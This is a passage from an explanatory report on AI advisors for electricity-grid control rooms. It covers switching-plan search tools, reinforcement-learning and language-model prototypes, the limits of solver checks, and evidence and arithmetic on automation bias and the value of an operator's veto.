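ways to divide 24 hours into six blocks. For each block, the program needs to find only the layouts that perform best in their worst hour. Once it had the power flows for every layout, it found all the best trade-offs in under three minutes. One plan kept the worst loading to about 80%, with five switches and up to three open couplers. Others stayed below 100% with a single switch.

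The team then gave the same problem to an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to existing plans and keeps the better ones. It had 30 minutes per run and 15 random starts for each setting. It found no plan that stayed below 100%, and its best version recovered 9 of the 83 best trade-offs.

An operator who had only the evolutionary search would have concluded that switching couldn't clear the overloads, and might have paid power stations unnecessarily to change their output. Nothing on the screen would have suggested otherwise, because every plan it offered was real and had correct figures. The comparison shows that a company should test any search on cases small enough to solve exactly. It covers only one day and did not include GridOptions' own algorithm, so it doesn't show how often TenneT's tool misses a good plan.

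Elia Group, whose companies run grids in Belgium and Germany, also uses evolutionary search in its ToOp tool, but the tool's speed makes up for some of the method's weakness. Westerbeck and colleagues ran it on graphics processors, which evaluated 768,064 layouts of one grid in three minutes. The software sorts layouts into 552 classes by how far they depart from the normal layout and compares them only within their class, so it keeps a simple plan even if a complicated one scores slightly better.

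The whole process takes under 15 minutes, about half of it spent loading the grid data. German planners have about 45 minutes for this step and Belgian planners aim for less than 30, so both have time left to review the proposals.

Westerbeck and colleagues tested ToOp on one moment of one past day on each of two European grids. ToOp's plans reduced the total overload that the worst failures would cause from 1,269 to 160 megawatts on the first grid and from 2,637 to 905 on the second. Another plan for the second grid reached 918 megawatts without splitting any substation. The 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds the normal forecast error, so operators would probably prefer the simpler plan.

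On the first grid, no single split or disconnection helped. The simplest useful plan needed two splits, or one split and two disconnections, because actions that made matters worse individually improved them in combination. If a switch jams or another emergency interrupts the operator halfway through such a plan, the grid may be worse off than before. Britain's National Energy System Operator says in its December 2025 report, *Network Topology Optimisation*, that the effect of carrying out only part of an optimal set of actions has no relationship to the result the software calculated. An advisor should therefore simulate every intermediate stage as well as the final one, and tell the operator which stages are safe to stop at.

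A search also optimises only what its designers wrote down. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators at European companies proposed grid layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the software, such as keeping voltages within safe limits, switching as little as possible and coordinating with neighbouring grids. Without these rules, a plan can score well in the software and still be unacceptable to an operator.

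### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action in a simulator, sees what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated days it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The usual total counts later rewards for less:

total = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, the agent gives a reward one hour ahead about 89% of its full weight, and one a day ahead about 6%. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how much a blackout tomorrow matters compared with a cost now.

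*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of public competitions run by the French grid company RTE and its partners. An AI agent receives the state of a simulated grid, including line loadings, generation and demand. A neural network scores the available actions, such as switching a line or reconnecting equipment inside a substation, and the agent picks one. The simulator then advances to the next time step, and the run ends early if the grid collapses.

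Results from 2022 show what learning added at that stage. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) compared several ways of running the same simulated grid:

| Method | Share of time steps survived |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | about 19% |
| Take the neural network's first choice | 50% |
| Try every switching action one step ahead and take the best | 61% |
| Change generation instead of switching | 74.5% |

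The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these figures don't predict how often a real grid would fail, but the network's first choice was still worse than an exhaustive search of every action. The researchers beat the exhaustive search by adding AlphaZero, a method first used for board games that combines a neural network with looking several moves ahead. Changing generation also kept the grid running longer than the exhaustive search did, but it took an average adjustment of 988 megawatts per step, which would be very expensive.

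The newest agents still look ahead before acting. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to AlphaZero's approach, and *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) uses rollouts, in which the software simulates the consequences of a candidate action before choosing it. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) adds an estimate of physical risk to the learned choice. The paper compares its agent with others, including one adapted from the 2023 competition winner, and measures both decision time and survival.

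Some of this work has moved from competition grids to company data. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari (2025) combined a learning phase with a short planning phase and produced day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes. The test used TenneT's historical data and was not run in live operation.

A trained agent is fast because most of its computation happens during training, but this also makes it dependent on the grid it was trained on. NESO lists fragility to changes in the network, larger errors on unfamiliar data and limited interpretability among the drawbacks of machine learning for this task. If a company builds a line or a large battery, the agent's training no longer matches the grid. The agent will still propose an action, and the operator won't be able to tell from the proposal alone whether it is a good one.

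### An agent that asks for help

RTE's 2021 competition tried to deal with this problem. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) asked for agents that warn the operator ahead of time when they have little confidence in their proposed actions. Each warning uses part of an attention budget, which represents the limited time an operator can spend on the agent's problems.

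Without the budget, an agent could warn at every step and never miss a failure. The budget makes it choose. Suppose a warning costs 1 point of attention and a failure without a warning costs 20. If p is the chance that the agent will fail, a warning is worthwhile when

20 × p > 1, or p > 5%.

When few warnings are left in the budget, each one is more valuable. If issuing a warning now means losing 5 points, the agent should not warn until the risk exceeds 25%.

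A good warning also has to come early, because of the handover problem Bainbridge described. An agent that can predict trouble half an hour ahead gives the operator time to work out the state of the grid while the grid is still within its limits.

The weak point is p, the agent's estimate of its own chance of failing. The estimate is most likely to be wrong in situations unlike the agent's training, where a warning would be most valuable. If the true risk is 30% and the agent puts it at 2%, it will stay silent even with a full budget. Engineers can test for this by collecting the occasions when an agent put the risk at about 5% and seeing whether it failed in about one in 20. They can run thousands of such cases in a simulator, but failures in a real control room would be so rare that the same check would take years.

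Even so, the attention budget is one of the better ideas from the competitions, because it treats the operator's time as limited. Any type of advisor could use it. GridOptions, for instance, could make no recommendations on days when the normal layout is safe.

### Learned control in an emergency

The same learning method can handle emergencies that are over in seconds. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's HADREC project trained agents to shed load when voltage stays low after a fault, as can happen when air conditioner motors stall and draw a lot of current. The learned controller uses voltages across an area to choose repeatedly during the event where to disconnect customers and how many, whereas conventional load shedding disconnects fixed blocks of customers.

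Its reward has to put a price on both kinds of harm. A simple version is

reward = − a × (voltage shortfall) − b × (load disconnected).

The higher the ratio of a to b, the more readily the controller cuts off customers. The engineers who set this ratio decide in advance how many customers to cut off for a given improvement in voltage, and it is uncomfortable to have that decision hidden in a line of code.

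The project's published tests from around 2020 used standard simulated grids with 39 and 300 nodes, so they are early evidence that the method can work but little evidence of how it would perform in a real emergency. The hardest problem is predicting how such a controller will act in an event its designers left out. A controller trained only on low-voltage faults has never been penalized for shedding load when voltage is too high, as it was in Spain in 2025. No operator could correct it in time, so a company would need to set fixed limits on it, such as a rule that blocks load shedding whenever voltage is above normal.

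### Language models that call a solver

Search tools and trained agents work on numbers. A language model can also read procedures, shift logs and maintenance notes, and an operator can question it in ordinary language. But it can give a plausible line loading without calculating it, so designers have it pass the calculation to a solver, a conventional program that solves the grid's equations.

In GridMind, a prototype that Argonne National Laboratory published in 2025, the user asks a question, such as which single failure would be most dangerous. The language model selects a solver, fills in its inputs and starts it. The solver computes the answer, and the model explains the result. GridMind can run contingency analysis and find the cheapest pattern of generation that respects the grid's limits. In tests on standard IEEE grids, every language model gave correct solutions, and smaller models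 were faster than larger ones and about as accurate.

Those standard grids typically have between 14 and 300 nodes, and their data are complete and consistent. The larger of the two grids in the ToOp study had 1,526 lines and transformers. Language models have improved a lot since GridMind's tests, so grid size may no longer be the main difficulty. The tests' use of clean data is a bigger reason for caution, because a control room's data are never complete and consistent during a disturbance.

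eGridGPT, a 2024 design from the laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, adds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that runs alongside the real one. The language model suggests an action, the twin tests it, and the operator decides. It is a proposal for how to arrange the work and comes without scores from a control room. The same laboratory's SEA-IT tool applies a similar idea to alarm floods. Other researchers have combined a language model with a reinforcement-learning agent for switching decisions, according to *Power Grid Topology Control*.

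Using a solver prevents invented arithmetic, but the model can still make errors before and after the calculation. It may set up the wrong case. If an operator mentions that a transformer is out for repair and the model leaves that out of the inputs, the solver will return a correct answer for a grid with that transformer still in service. The model may also misdescribe a correct result, for example by reporting the second-worst failure as the worst.

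Errors also add up when the software works through many steps alone. If a task takes ten steps and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right in

0.99^10 = 90%

of cases. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn about this kind of accumulation in AI agents. They also separate explanations that offer testable evidence from stories that merely justify an outcome afterwards. A fluent paragraph about why a line is overloaded may be of the second kind. The operator would learn more from a short list of what the solver assumed, such as which equipment was out of service, which failures it simulated and how old the measurements were.

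### What a solver check proves

All these designs rely on simulation to catch bad proposals, so it matters what a passed test means. The cheapest test is DC power flow. Despite the name, it is an approximation for alternating-current grids, and it calculates the flow on a line as

flow = (phase angle at one end − phase angle at the other) / reactance.

The phase angles describe how far ahead or behind the voltage at each end of the line is in its cycle, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current. The formula assumes normal voltage everywhere and ignores reactive power. NESO puts the usual error at 1–2% and the extremes at about 25%.

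The errors grow when the grid is under stress. Suppose the DC calculation shows a line at 95% of its limit. Current heats the line, and carrying the same power takes more current as voltage falls. If the voltage is 10% low, the true loading is 95 / 0.9 = 106%, so the check passes an overloaded line. Reactive power would increase the current further.

On ToOp's second test grid, only 16.9% of the layouts the DC search proposed passed the full alternating-current (AC) check. About a quarter failed because the full calculation showed no improvement or even more overloads. In many other cases the calculation reached no solution, and Westerbeck and colleagues suspect that voltage collapse explains a large part of these. An advisor that stopped after the DC step would have offered operators mostly bad plans whose DC figures looked good.

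A more complete check costs more computing time and still covers only part of what can go wrong:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DC N-1 analysis | Estimated power flows stay within line limits after each listed failure | Voltage, reactive power, stability |
| AC N-1 analysis | Currents and voltages are within limits once the grid has settled after each listed failure | Whether the grid settles at all, and what protection does on the way |
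| Short-circuit calculation | Breakers can interrupt the current of a fault in the new layout | Stability and ordinary overloads |
| Dynamic simulation | The grid stays stable through the simulated faults | Faults nobody simulated, and equipment that behaves differently from its model |

Few tools run all of these checks. ToOp stops after the second and leaves short-circuit and stability studies to the operators. The German research project *InnOpTEM*, which developed four methods for choosing switching actions, found that operators would still have to check busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power that might shift into lower-voltage grids. These studies take time and expertise. If an advisor takes 15 of the operator's 20 minutes to deliver a plan, the remaining checks may not happen, although the screen will show the plan as passed.

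### What no solver can catch

Every check in the table relies on a model of the grid, and if the model is wrong, an unsafe plan can still pass. In the N-1 example, three identical lines carry 1,400 megawatts between them, and if one fails, the other two can safely carry the load. But if a crew has already taken one out for maintenance and nobody has updated the model, the plan still passes, even though losing another line would load the last to 140% of its rating.

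Real-time measurements would probably reveal the mistake, because each line would be carrying 700 megawatts instead of 467. A plan for tomorrow can't be checked against measurements, so it depends on the outage schedule being right.

Wrong measurements or models can make a calculation misleading even if its arithmetic is correct. MISO's model in 2003 showed an out-of-service line as in service, and Red Eléctrica's calculations in 2025 assumed that generators would meet their obligations. NESO found that the quality of input data and the match between grid models strongly affect the results of switching tools. Most suppliers have to build a separate copy of the grid model because their tools don't connect fully with the control room's systems, so a change that engineers enter in one copy may be missing from the other.

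Repeating a solver check doesn't help when the data are wrong. Suppose 100 of an advisor's 1,000 proposals are bad, 80 because the advisor miscalculated and 20 because the data were wrong. If a solver using the same data catches 95% of the miscalculations and none of the data errors, it stops 76 bad proposals and lets 24 through. The share of approved proposals that are bad falls from 10% to 2.6%, but 20 of the remaining 24 come from bad data, and a second run of the solver would pass all 20 again.

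Catching those takes a different source of information, such as a phone call to the crew or the neighbouring control room, or measurements of how the grid responds. If an advisor predicts that the first switching step will lower a line's current by 80 amperes and the current rises instead, the operator should stop and find out why before taking the second. This works only if the first step is safe even when the prediction is wrong, and on the line in northern Germany in 2006 it was not.

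Operators have more time to do this with plans made a day ahead. Viebahn and colleagues suggest re-evaluating these plans later with real-time data, since day-ahead forecasts usually contain errors. A company could rerun the check an hour before each planned switch and withdraw the plan if the grid no longer matches the forecast.

### What is in control rooms in late 2026

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a company like TenneT. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) also describes it as deployed, with a 24-hour forecast horizon. Operators can sort, filter and inspect its plans, but they still can't give it a new constraint and ask it to search again. TenneT has designs for a version that would allow this.

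Whether a tool is the "first" depends on what counts as AI. GridOptions finds its plans by calculation and search, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a future way to speed up the version they describe. NESO's survey found partly developed switching tools in operation at 13 grid companies, and many of these tools use conventional optimisation.

| Tool | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
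| GridOptions (TenneT) | Search over switching plans | In use in the control room |
| ToOp (Elia Group) | Evolutionary search with an AC check | Under evaluation by planners at two companies in May 2026 |
| Agents from RTE's competitions | Reinforcement learning | Simulated grids |
| HADREC | Reinforcement learning for emergencies | Simulated grids |
| GridMind and eGridGPT | Language model with simulation | Prototype and design |

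According to NESO's report, existing tools are confined to test environments or give control rooms only limited support. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators, and the screens suit specialists better than people on shift. No tool handles overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Still, one North American tool for relieving overloads has saved $100 million in congestion costs. NESO describes its own process in Britain as wholly manual and expects full automation to cost £50–100 million and take about ten years.

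Some of the most useful new control-room software makes no recommendations. *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (DataCentreNews UK, April 2026) reported that TenneT had started using an in-house platform that runs its standard security calculations at least ten times faster. With faster checks, operators can test their own ideas when they would previously have had to guess, and an AI advisor's plan can go through a full AC check instead of a DC one.

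The tools closest to daily use deal mainly with the next day's overloads, which people have hours to consider, so they provide little experience with advice that an operator must judge within minutes. Developers are moving toward faster advice. In September 2026, LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, hosted a demonstration that combined ToOp with a program for adjusting generation and power-flow equipment. The developers say the combination can work in real time.

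## Whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice

Faster advice helps only if grid operators can tell which advice to follow. Every AI advisor is sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is to have a person approve each proposal. For this to work, operators have to reject bad proposals without rejecting too many good ones.

### Trust and reliance

Trusting automation is different from relying on it, which means actually using it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. People usually rely on automation they trust, but an operator may trust an advisor and have no time to open it. People may also use automation that works poorly because they can't cope without it. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation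 plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation during faults, when they could no longer run the plant by hand.

Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, means following automation when it is wrong or in situations it can't handle. Under-reliance, which they call disuse, means rejecting it when it is right. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

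Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, but matching on average is not enough. Suppose an advisor is right 99% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time in storms. If storms make up a tenth of its cases, it is right about 95% of the time overall. An operator who always gives it 95% trust is well calibrated on average but trusts it far too much in a storm. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows such differences in capability.

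Recording each person's decision before and after they see advice is a better way to study how they use it than a questionnaire, which measures trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses before-and-after decisions to measure how often people judging possible intrusions into drone systems switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

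### A Swiss advisor that operators hardly used

Switzerland's grid company built an AI tool to advise its operators on control energy, the extra power they buy or sell to keep generation and demand in balance. According to Swissgrid (2026), the operators were sceptical of the prototype. They had done the job for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time.

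The company brought interns into the control centre to help raise the usage rate. It then turned the tool into an autopilot that chooses and activates control energy by itself, and put it into operation between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly.

The operators clearly were not using the advisor, but it is less clear that they were wrong. Swissgrid does not report how often the ignored advice was better than what the operators did. It also describes the project's shared goal as getting the usage rate as high as possible. That target is risky because a high rate can mean either that operators recognise good advice or that they accept everything.

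### Trials with grid operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant trial, which tested GridOptions, the TenneT tool that searches for switching plans. Researchers from TenneT, Fontys University and Linköping University worked with all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and did 11 small tasks in the control room. Three later did more open-ended tasks and rated the tool's usability and the workload.

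| Measure | Operators | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

Nobody failed a task, and four of the eight needed no help. The scores from three operators are less informative, because the researchers chose two of the three for their excellent results on the earlier tasks. A workload of zero probably also reflects how calm the test was.

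A more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the trial included no case in which GridOptions gave poor advice. The trial therefore shows that operators can use the tool and like it, but not whether they would notice a bad plan.

The operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they open a drawing of the substation and look at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This saves time with a familiar plan, but they could easily miss an error in a plan that only looked familiar, so the habit deserves a follow-up.

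An earlier American study, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), did include advice worth rejecting. The researchers tested ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommends remedies when contingency analysis finds a problem. Their results come from one pilot participant, who solved seven scenarios on a simulated 118-node grid, with and without ACAT. They timed him, recorded his heartbeat as a sign of mental effort, scored his solutions and asked about his trust after each trial.

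He took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In five, he trusted it less than the written operating procedures on every measure, with average ratings of about 2 out of 5 for ACAT and 3 for the procedures. He had good reason to distrust it, because it recommended shedding load too often, although he solved every scenario without doing so. It also identified places by node number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it.

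His low trust was therefore at least partly calibrated. In one scenario, however, he solved the problem with about half as much change to the grid when he had ACAT, yet he still rated ACAT below the procedures. He also took about twice as long with it, and practice may explain some of the improvement because he had solved the same scenario before.

In another trial, the participant found a solution that removed every violation in the simulator's study mode, but he didn't carry it out fully on the simulated real grid. He left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the problem would clear without it, and the problem didn't clear.

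An older study at the same laboratory had more participants but didn't test an AI advisor. In *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (2009), Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues gave seven power-system professionals new displays for contingency analysis and for spotting bad measurements. The displays made no significant difference to overall performance, which Greitzer and colleagues attributed to the small sample and too little training with the tools.

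A larger European project, AI4REALNET, is preparing better tests. The project's progress report up to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios across power grids, railways and air traffic, with procedures for measuring trust and workload, but contains no results from operators. The project has also made its grid assistant, AINETUS, open source, according to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, so other companies could run their own trials.

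The direct evidence comes from eight operators who saw no bad advice and one participant who saw a lot of it. That is far too little to estimate how often grid operators would catch an advisor's mistakes.

### Automation bias in medicine

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, are much stronger for doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

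| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Other tasks give quite different figures. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which computers misread electrocardiograms as showing an irregular heart rhythm, and clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. Automation bias varies too much between tasks for a grid company to borrow a single rate from other studies.

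*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, they are juggling several tasks and they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions are common in a control room. The bias toward accepting the machine's advice is reportedly strongest when it advises that a case is normal. The equivalent for a grid operator is an advisor that shows no overloads for tomorrow, which leaves the operator with nothing to approve and little reason to look further.

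Better automation can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand.

Grid operators may be better placed than the radiologists to catch bad advice, because they work with colleagues, can run a simulation and often see the grid respond within seconds. But the radiologists judged only one image at a time, while an operator may have to assess advice when another line is about to trip. The experiments are good evidence that expertise alone doesn't protect people from bad advice, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often operators would follow it.

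### People and AI together

Operators in the same control room can both accept bad advice and reject good advice, so the combined effect of these errors matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a grid operator would with an AI advisor.

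They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |
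| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last two rows matter most for a control room. People improved on the AI's results when they were better at the task than the AI, and made them worse when they were not.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

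The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 newer results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. GridOptions' evaluation also didn't test the AI by itself.

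Results differed greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and many of the participants were students or online workers. In the 2026 analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other people, which suggests that trained operators might do better than the average. So the meta-analyses can't predict the result for a particular control room, but they are a strong reason to doubt the common assumption that adding a person's approval always makes a system safer.

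### Time pressure and explanations

Time pressure can make operators rely on an advisor more or less. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists overload, complexity and fatigue among the conditions that worsen over-reliance, and takes its typical examples from aviation. But at Swissgrid, busy operators didn't use the advisor. The difference may be in how much effort the software requires. A busy person is likely to accept advice that is already on the screen and needs one click, but is likely to do without it if they have to open another program and study it.

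Operators also check less when they are busy. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. In quiet periods, the operators compared forecasts, weather, market prices and live measurements before settling on an explanation. During an overload, they sometimes watched only the bars showing line loads. An operator who has time to question advice in a demonstration may not have time to do so when a line is about to trip.

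The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That is only an association, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too.

An "explanation" can also mean anything from a fluent justification to a list of assumptions that the operator can check. ACAT's participant needed the names of the substations, which are simpler than either.

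### When a veto helps

A short calculation shows when an operator's right to refuse improves the result. It needs three probabilities:

- p is the chance that the advisor is right;
- f is the chance that the operator wrongly overrides good advice;
- c is the chance that the operator replaces bad advice with a good action.

There are two ways to end up with a good action. Either the advice is good and the operator lets it through, or it is bad and the operator corrects it. So

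joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

Without a veto, accuracy is simply p. Subtracting p from the joint accuracy leaves (1 − p)c − pf, so the veto helps only if

(1 − p)c > pf.

The left side is the bad advice that the operator corrects, and the right side is the good advice that the operator spoils.

As an illustration, let p = 0.95, f = 0.05 and c = 0.40. These numbers are invented. Then

joint accuracy = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9025 + 0.02 = 0.9225.

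The operator and advisor together are right 92.25% of the time, compared with 95% for the advisor alone. Out of 1,000 proposals, the operator corrects 20 of the 50 bad ones but spoils about 48 of the 950 good ones. To match the advisor's accuracy, the operator would have to correct 95% of the bad advice or spoil no more than about 2% of the good advice.

This result depends heavily on how good the advisor is. With the same operator:

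| Advisor alone | Advisor with the operator's veto | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 points |
| 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 points |
| 95% | 92.25% | −2.75 points |
| 99% | 94.45% | −4.55 points |

The break-even point is c / (c + f), or about 89%. The veto may do worse in practice than the bottom rows indicate, because people tend to catch fewer errors as automation becomes more reliable.

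The mammography experiment provides real values for the formula. Of the 40 later suggestions, 28 were right, so p = 0.70. Using the radiologists' scores, the formula gives a joint accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, by about one percentage point.

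These figures don't show that an advisor with 95% accuracy should run the grid alone. If the operator alone would be right 85% of the time, the joint accuracy of 92.25% is a clear improvement on today. Nobody has yet measured p for an advisor in real grid emergencies. A tool that was right 95% of the time in tests might be right 70% of the time in a storm. The table's top row shows that the operator would then be very useful, so the veto is partly a safeguard against having overestimated the advisor.

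The formula also counts refusing good advice as a mistake unless the operator takes another good action instead. Grid problems often have several good solutions. An operator who turns down a good switching plan and safely adjusts generation has spent some money but hasn't endangered anything. f could therefore be much lower than the share of proposals that operators refuse.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

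Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but on a grid some are far worse than others. Let B be the cost of carrying out a bad action and R the cost of wrongly refusing a good one. The veto then reduces the expected cost if

(1 − p)c × B > pf × R.

With the same illustrative probabilities, this is true when B is more than 0.0475 / 0.02, or about 2.4 times R.

Suppose an advisor proposes switching plans for tomorrow, and 5% of them are bad. Accepting a bad plan might trip a line, at a cost of 20 units, while refusing a good one means paying a power station to change its output, at a cost of 1. Without the veto, the expected cost per proposal is 0.05 × 20 = 1. With the veto, operators refuse a good plan in 4.75% of cases and accept a bad one in 3%, so the expected cost is 0.0475 × 1 + 0.03 × 20, or about 0.65. The veto reduces the expected cost by about a third, even though it lowers accuracy.

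In an emergency, however, rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice. Suppose the advisor recommends disconnecting some customers to prevent a blackout. Disconnecting them unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm, and refusing when it is necessary does 20. The expected harm is 0.05 units without the veto and 0.98 with it. The simulations of the 2003 blackout suggest that a ratio this large is plausible, because the blackout cut off about 40 times as much load as investigators thought operators could have shed to avert it.

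The same operator can therefore be a good check on one kind of action and a dangerous check on another. These examples use the same f and c for both, but operators would probably be more reluctant to disconnect customers than to approve a switch. That would raise f for disconnections, where wrong refusals do the most harm.

### When the operator and the advisor share the same bad data

The value of c depends on whether the operator knows something that the advisor doesn't. If both rely on the same wrong data, the operator will see advice that fits everything on the screen and approve it.

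Suppose a bad action costs 4 times as much as a wrong refusal. If the operator catches 40% of bad advice (c = 0.40), the veto lowers the expected cost from 0.20 to about 0.17. Now suppose half of the bad advice comes from a data fault that also misleads the operator, who catches none of it. If the operator still catches 40% of the rest, c falls to 0.20 and the expected cost with the veto rises to about 0.21, slightly worse than having no veto, even though the operator is no less skilled.

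Operators can reject good advice when it conflicts with their own displays. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators rejected accurate warnings from other companies because their own screens showed no problem. Operators could reject an AI advisor's warnings for the same reason, even when the advisor has better data than their displays.

GridOptions takes its data from the forecasting software that TenneT's operators consult, so comparing the two is a weak check. Koster watched an operator see a line reach 110% of its limit in the live measurements, then open the forecast and find no overload there. The operator had already begun to prepare a backup plan. If he had trusted the forecast over the measurements, he would have lost time while the load climbed to 120%.

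Live measurements gave this operator independent evidence. A company that wants its operators' veto to be useful should protect such sources, even if the advisor makes them seem redundant most days.

### Offering several plans

The calculation can also test proposed remedies. Because good advice is far more common than bad, a good remedy must raise c without raising f much. If a warning to "be careful with the AI" raised c from 0.40 to 0.60 but also raised f from 0.05 to 0.08, accuracy in the main example would fall from 92.25% to about 90.4%.

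Showing several plans, as GridOptions does, is promising by this test. An operator who dislikes one plan can pick another that the software has already simulated instead of improvising, which should reduce the harm from refusals. Offering a choice won't help when all the plans share the same fault, and no trial has yet shown that it makes operators better at spotting a bad plan.

Comparing plans also takes time. Koster and colleagues designed different ways of working with GridOptions depending on how much time the operator has. For tomorrow's problems, the operator and software would develop families of plans for several weather forecasts. During an unexpected outage, the operator would limit the search, for example to one region and a maximum of five minutes, and settle on a single plan. The researchers developed these designs from control-room sessions and have not tested how they affect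 operators' reliance on the software.

### Stating one's own view first

Another remedy is to have operators record their own diagnosis or preferred action before they see the advice. They can then compare the two and investigate where they differ. This also gives them a little practice at solving problems unaided.

There is little evidence that operators use advice better if they form their own answer before seeing it. Experiments often record people's views before and after advice to measure reliance, but this doesn't show that answering first improves reliance. People who have committed to an answer might also defend it too stubbornly, which would raise f. An operator with 15 minutes can't spend five of them writing a plan that the software could have produced at once.

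A shorter version could work under pressure. The operator might enter only which line worries them most and which equipment is out of service. If the advisor's inputs differ, the software can show the difference before showing a plan. This would take seconds and catch some data faults that comparing finished plans would miss.

### Training on the advisor's failures

Operators also need to see the advisor fail. ACAT's participant said he wasn't comfortable trusting the advisor because he had too little experience with it to know how reliable it was. Operators gain this experience slowly in ordinary work. If an advisor is right 95% of the time, an operator will see about ten bad proposals in every 200, and may not find out that they were bad.

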